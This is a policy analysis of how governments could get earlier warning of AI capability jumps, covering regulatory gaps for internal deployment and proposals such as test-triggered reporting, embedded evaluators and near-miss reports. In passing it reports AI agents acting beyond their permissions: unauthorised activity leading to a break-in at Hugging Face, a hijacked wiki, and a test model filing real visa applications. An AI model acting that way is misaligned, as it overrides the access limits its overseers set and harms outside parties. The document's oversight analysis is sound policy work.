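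These factors describe an average trend, which a capability jump would exceed. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. A jump worth seven months of METR's trend would multiply the length of tasks a model can complete by about 3.8 on the day it appeared, before counting any delay in reporting.

The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the same is true of the 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 during a three-month delay. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

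The task lengths themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little when comparing one month with the next, but it matters a lot to an official who wants to know whether a model can complete a particular week-long attack. Danger also does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length. A model that can handle tasks 1.78 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might now be able to finish an attack that used to fail at the last step.

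### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) explains why the rules work badly for internal use. It examines the EU's AI Act and Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Kwon and Casper argue that all four inherit an assumption from product safety law that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. They identify three resulting gaps: unclear scope, static compliance and unequal information.

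Under SB 53, labs are expected to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A lab could therefore dispute whether the rule covers its internal use at all. This hardly affects a planned release, since deploying the model triggers the review anyway, but it could affect the whole year of internal research.

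The missing definition may matter less than they suggest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires labs to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. What a lab can decide is mainly when to make an assessment.

Kwon and Casper favour the broad reading of the EU's AI Act. They think it covers most internal models, because staff normally use a model as part of a larger system with tools and access to the company's computers. They also think the exemption for scientific research should not cover a lab that uses AI to speed up its commercial development. If the courts agree, the Commission should get its notice on day −77 even if the lab plans a year of internal research. A small model is a different problem, because it clearly falls outside the rules.

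Kwon and Casper use "static compliance" to mean that officials or labs check a system at set moments while the lab keeps changing it. In their example, a lab assesses a model in January and then trains it a little further every day in February. By March it may be a very different model, although the lab's own criteria did not require it to disclose any single change. Ten improvements of 6 per cent, each easy to dismiss as immaterial, compound to a gain of 79 per cent, about equal to three months on METR's trend.

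This gap matters most when a lab improves an existing model. The Code names extra tools and extra computing during use as changes that can require a new Model Report, but the lab decides whether they are material. The quarterly summaries would also go out of date quickly during the year of internal research. The gap matters less for a planned release, though the lab could keep improving the model after officials tested it.

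The information gap is partly circular, because a regulator must know that a model falls under its authority before it can demand documents, but may need the documents to find that out. The proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would put little pressure on a lab that was not releasing anything. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials will know which companies to ask, but the register does not list internal models.

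If a release is planned, US officials can close the information gap on day 60, but during the year of internal research the gap lasts eleven months. The EU notice helps with large models because the Commission can ask about a model once it knows the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the current text of the Act, the Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. American officials might first hear of a model there, although the list must protect trade secrets and the article sets no timetable for it. If a lab keeps a small model to itself, officials do not know there is a model to ask about.

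### Would officials find out anyway?

The best objection is that formal deadlines matter little because officials hear about important models informally. Mythos supports this objection. Senior US officials knew of the model within 33 days of wide internal use, and the press had already found a leaked draft. A similar briefing on day 33 of the planned release would give officials 120 days before the attack, compared with 93 under the federal framework.

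Labs also publish information that no law requires. In November 2026, OpenAI released its internal record of pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as accepting that this would help competitors but considering shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures but noted that labs rarely share such data. These records cover only the first stage of training.

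Insiders had also warned publicly that AI was speeding up research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named it as his first concern in September, according to Brinsa. Mowshowitz argues that METR's finding in November should have surprised nobody. He notes that insiders were already "shouting from the rooftops" and that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a September system card, but he adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If specialists gave these warnings too little weight, officials probably did too. Officials also had reason to be cautious about claims from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful.

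The objection is strong for a planned release but much weaker for the year of internal research. A lab that is not launching a model has no customers testing it, no partners to brief and no draft announcement to leave in an open data store. Competition may even encourage secrecy, since the model gives the lab the greatest advantage while rivals have nothing like it. Employees may still talk, but some at OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about the hijacked German wiki, even though the evidence was on a public website.

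When the gain comes from better methods, officials would probably see the improved product soon enough. They might not learn how the lab achieved the gain, or how much more improvement the method could produce. Labs guard that information closely, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

Informal news also reaches only the officials a lab chooses to tell and any others who hear it from them. Hearing the news does not guarantee access to the model, as CISA found with Mythos.

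## What changes would give governments earlier warning, and what would they cost?

Governments would learn of a capability jump sooner if labs had to report after a test result or once they began using a model internally, rather than when they planned a release or after an injury. Several proposals from 2026 would make this change. Labs would have to give up some secrecy and working time, and governments would need far more expert staff than they have.

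California has moved fastest. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September revived the "kill switch" that he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. On 18 November the Governor of California published the resulting recommendations:

- The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment.
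- Labs would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Legislators introduced bills less than three weeks later. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two, both dated 7 December. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would toughen SB 53, lower its threshold to 10²⁵ operations and place independent evaluators inside labs. SB 27 would deliberately slow some AI research. Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

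OpenAI had already said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request has no legal force, but OpenAI made it soon after its break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law's scope.

The table shows how the main changes would affect the same imaginary lab as before. The capability appears on day 0 and the lab's tests find it on day 21. We also assume that the lab opens the model to all its researchers on day 30, and that a new law gives labs 72 hours to report a test result.

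| Change | Latest first notice of the capability | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| None (present rules) | Day 60 if partners get the model on day 90; day 112 if the lab keeps it, and only if California's summary mentions it | SB 53 is in force; the federal framework is voluntary |
| Report a capability when a test finds it | Day 24 | AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026 |
| Notify before wide internal use | Day 30 | A request to the Senate from campaigners, September 2026 |
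| Report monthly on the pace of research | Day 51 | SB 27, introduced on 7 December 2026, includes a monthly report |
| Outside evaluators test every two weeks during training | Day 14, if the test works | AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would place evaluators in labs |
| Call a named federal office at once | Day 21 | Voluntary; officials began designing a process for incidents in October 2026 |

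### Reporting a capability when a test finds it

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to this. According to the think tank IFP, it would require reports even on models that never leave the lab, including any model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill as covering dangerous capabilities generally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades labs on safety, urges OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

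A report on day 24 would reach officials 36 days before the federal access window opens for a planned release. If the lab kept the model for a year of research, the report would have to name the capability and would come 88 days before the latest date for California's summary. If the law had no computing threshold, it would also cover a dangerous model that was trained with too little computing power to count under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

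The main objection is that labs could game the trigger. A lab that runs no test has no result to report, and one that elicits its model's abilities poorly can honestly report a low score. Researchers normally tell a model what to do, so a lab could also argue that a model that doubles the pace of research when told to has not done so "unprompted". Even a careful threshold leaves room for dispute. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had reached one.

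A legislature could address much of this by separating the duty to test from the duty to report. Companies above a threshold for training compute or spending would have to run a minimum set of tests, and the results would determine what they must report. Outside evaluators could repeat a sample of the tests. A small developer with an unusually good method might still not have to test at all. Lowering the threshold would catch more such developers, but a new set of hard tasks can cost more than $1 million, a small expense for a frontier lab but possibly more than a start-up could afford.

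### Notice before wide internal use

On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to require independent evaluation of models before deployment "both internally and externally". The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread.

Such a rule would have given officials notice of Mythos Preview by 24 February, up to 33 days before the press reported that they knew. In the example of the imaginary lab's year of internal research, officials would get notice on day 30, which is 305 days before the federal access window. The rule would help most with models that officials would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

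But internal use has no obvious starting point. Engineers may use a checkpoint to debug the training run that produced it, and a lab that had to notify the state about every checkpoint would send notices all year. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a ballot initiative with this problem. It would require companies to notify a new state commission before "expanding AI system capabilities", which could describe almost everything a frontier lab does.

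A narrower trigger would be easier to apply. For example, a law might require notice before more than 100 employees can use a model, or before the model can change training code without a person approving each change. A lab could avoid the first condition by limiting access to 99 people, but if it also avoided the second, it would lose much of the model's value for research. The law could let the lab carry on working once it had sent the notice, without waiting for permission. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos widely, which suggests that a short check at this point is practical.

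The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress with the most detailed rules, is milder. It would require a lab to describe in its public safety framework how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. Officials would learn the procedure but not when the lab used it.

SB 27 would go much further by imposing a delay before a lab could use a new model for AI research. Outsiders could test the model in the meantime, but the lab would have to do its AI research without it, and a Chinese competitor would face no such delay. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

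### Regular reports on the pace of research

IFP lists many things labs could disclose about automated research, including how the number of human researchers changes as AI use grows, how often people review the AI's work, and how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed. The most useful item for early warning is the difference in test scores between a lab's internal and public models. If that difference doubled in a month, an official would have reason to ask why, even if no score had crossed a threshold.

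Monthly reports would also be more current than California's quarterly summaries, but a single report could not establish that research had sped up. METR needed about a year of faster progress to do so with any confidence. Governments would need a series of reports, and a government that waits for signs of acceleration before collecting the figures will have no earlier ones for comparison.

IFP opposes a legal mandate to disclose these measures. It wants labs to publish most of them voluntarily, and would limit compulsory publication to information about managing risks. Some object that publication would help rivals, but IFP argues that leading labs in the United States and China probably know the industry-wide figures already, except for new breakthroughs.

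That answer is reasonable for general facts about AI progress, but voluntary publication seems a poor way to learn that one lab has suddenly sped up. Anthropic cooperated closely with METR and still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A confidential duty to report a few numbers would be safer for the lab and more useful to the government. An official needs to know that research is going twice as fast, and perhaps how much of the work AI does. The lab could report both without describing the method.

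### Testing during training

Only more frequent testing can shorten the time between a capability appearing and the lab noticing it. In the earlier example, with an attack on day 105, a government that needed 90 days' warning had to know by day 15. A report within 72 hours of the lab's own test would have given it 81 days. Evaluators who tested every two weeks could have found the capability by day 14 and given the government 91 days, provided their test could detect a capability that had only just appeared.

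AB 1's embedded evaluators could do such tests. The bill would extend California's rules to model development and to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). IFP suggests that CAISI place its own staff in the labs. A CAISI employee already works for the government, whereas an outside evaluator such as METR may have to keep a finding confidential until the lab agrees to publish it. A law that puts evaluators in labs should therefore specify to whom they must report their findings, and how soon.

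Finding enough evaluators may take years. California has enacted two laws on independent assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor's office says set the first such standards in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But the state's registry of AI auditors does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). If AB 1 passes soon, labs may have to admit evaluators before the state has a working system for vetting them.

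The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another source of testers. The Federation objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps to set the secret standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do not depend on money from the labs, and many of their staff already work on classified projects. The agencies would still make the final decision.

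The proposal has no official backing yet, though the agencies could probably adopt much of it without a new law. Its main drawback is an extra step between the lab and the officials who decide. The federation replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which addresses the expense better than the delay. When the imaginary lab released its model to partners on day 90, officials had three days to spare, and a four-day independent assessment would have used them up. The agencies could avoid this by warning utilities while the assessors worked.

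The order still lets labs decide whether to offer their models, so independent assessors would make the government's judgement more reliable but would not make the first warning come earlier. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner, which might save more time. A water company that knew it qualified could arrange its contracts and staff before a dangerous model existed, and would then need fewer than 90 days once such a model appeared.

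### Reporting near misses

California's recommendations call for wider incident reporting, but their summary doesn't give every detail of the new duty. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a more specific brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and labs would have to preserve the relevant data.

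The Hugging Face case shows roughly how much time this could save. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. If the team had noticed it on 31 May and had to report it within 72 hours, officials would have known by 3 June, 38 days before the agents were at work on Hugging Face's servers. California's ordinary 15-day deadline would still have given officials 26 days' warning. They would have learned that the agents could communicate and reach the internet, but probably not that a large attack would follow.

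Near misses may also be too trivial to matter. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the department processed none of them. An official would want to know that a model could mistake a real system for a test, but would not need 20 separate reports. OpenAI has reviewed billions of agent runs. If one in a million were a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

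Regulators could require urgent reports only when an agent escapes its test environment, obtains credentials or attacks an outsider, and accept reports of other incidents in monthly batches. GovAI also recommends piloting a "safe harbor", which would give labs some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. Without that protection, a lab's lawyers might advise it not to investigate too closely.

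### A confidential route to the defenders

The White House's AI task force has begun to build part of this. According to Hoefer, in October it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a way for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents at about the same time.

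The process would be more useful for early warning if labs could also use it to report a dangerous capability that hasn't caused an incident. A call on day 21 would avoid the 18 days that the imaginary lab's lawyers and managers spent discussing the result. The call would also have to reach someone who knew what to do with the information. Australian officials lost nine days after OpenAI emailed a public inbox about the Medicare breach.

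The labs and the US government have recently shown that such a route can work. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December the government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and were working with the government on the response. The public warning went out even though the NSA, which both makes and breaks codes, might have preferred to keep such weaknesses secret.

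It is still only one case, and outsiders would not know if an agency had used a weakness before warning anyone. That is the main objection to having labs notify the NSA first. A statute could require labs to send the same report to a civilian agency, such as CISA or CAISI, and set a deadline for warning the owners of vulnerable systems. IFP proposes making CAISI the government's hub for AI expertise, with other agencies handling biological, cyber and financial risks. Sending the report to a second agency would mean more people could leak it, but an agency that could act on it in secret seems the greater danger when hospitals and utilities need time to prepare.

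### Powers to delay a threat

Shutdown orders and caps on research could make a late warning useful by delaying the harm, though they would not make warnings come earlier. California officials can now do little more than advise and warn. The proposed emergency power would let them order a lab to switch off a model, but such an order could not shut down a stolen copy of the weights or a similar model in another country.

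The state's report recommends a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because the danger may be clear only when it is too late. Their argument is strongest if the state has no regular information about the pace of research, since officials would then be unlikely to recognise when to act. But a cap imposed now would also slow useful research, on the basis of a risk that is hard to measure. Monthly reports would make the standby power more credible by helping officials judge when to use it.

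Senators have discussed similar powers. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a possible "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which includes a federal testing role, is a set of principles and not yet a bill (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

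### One federal law or several state laws?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with support from both parties. It would set uniform national standards. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, much as they now do in California, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Commerce houses CAISI, so the summaries would go to a department with staff who can test models.

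*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. For early warning, a single recipient in Washington would be simpler and would remove the question of whether Cal OES may share a summary. But if Congress overrode California's law before AB 1 took effect and then required only periodic summaries, the government could lose embedded evaluators and still get reports no sooner than it does now.

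A national law need not burden small companies much. The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AB 1's lower threshold would cover more models, including many that SB 53 does not, but the EU's experts expect hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Mowshowitz says the meaningful restrictions in both California bills apply only to frontier labs.

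### Can governments handle the information?

Every change here would give governments more of a lab's secrets. A spy who cannot get into Anthropic might find it easier to get into a state office, and an official who knows about an unreleased model could trade on that knowledge once the company's shares are on the market. Regulators can reduce these risks by collecting less. To prepare defences, they need to know the capability, the date, the evidence and the number of people with access. They rarely need the weights or the training method, and testers who do need the model can often examine it on the lab's own computers.

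The lack of expert staff is harder to fix, because labs can pay experts far more than a government can. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 employees and at least $84 million a year, which is more than eight times its present budget and about the same as the budget of Britain's AISI. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested between $50 million and $100 million. Until the agencies have recruited these experts, a short notice that a named official reads the same day would be more useful than a long monthly report that waits to be read.

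More staff would not stop political leaders from misusing what they learn. An administration could use early knowledge of a model to favour one company or punish another, and the current one has already fought with Anthropic over military use. Sending the same notice to a congressional committee would make such misuse harder to hide and let Congress check whether the agencies had warned anyone.
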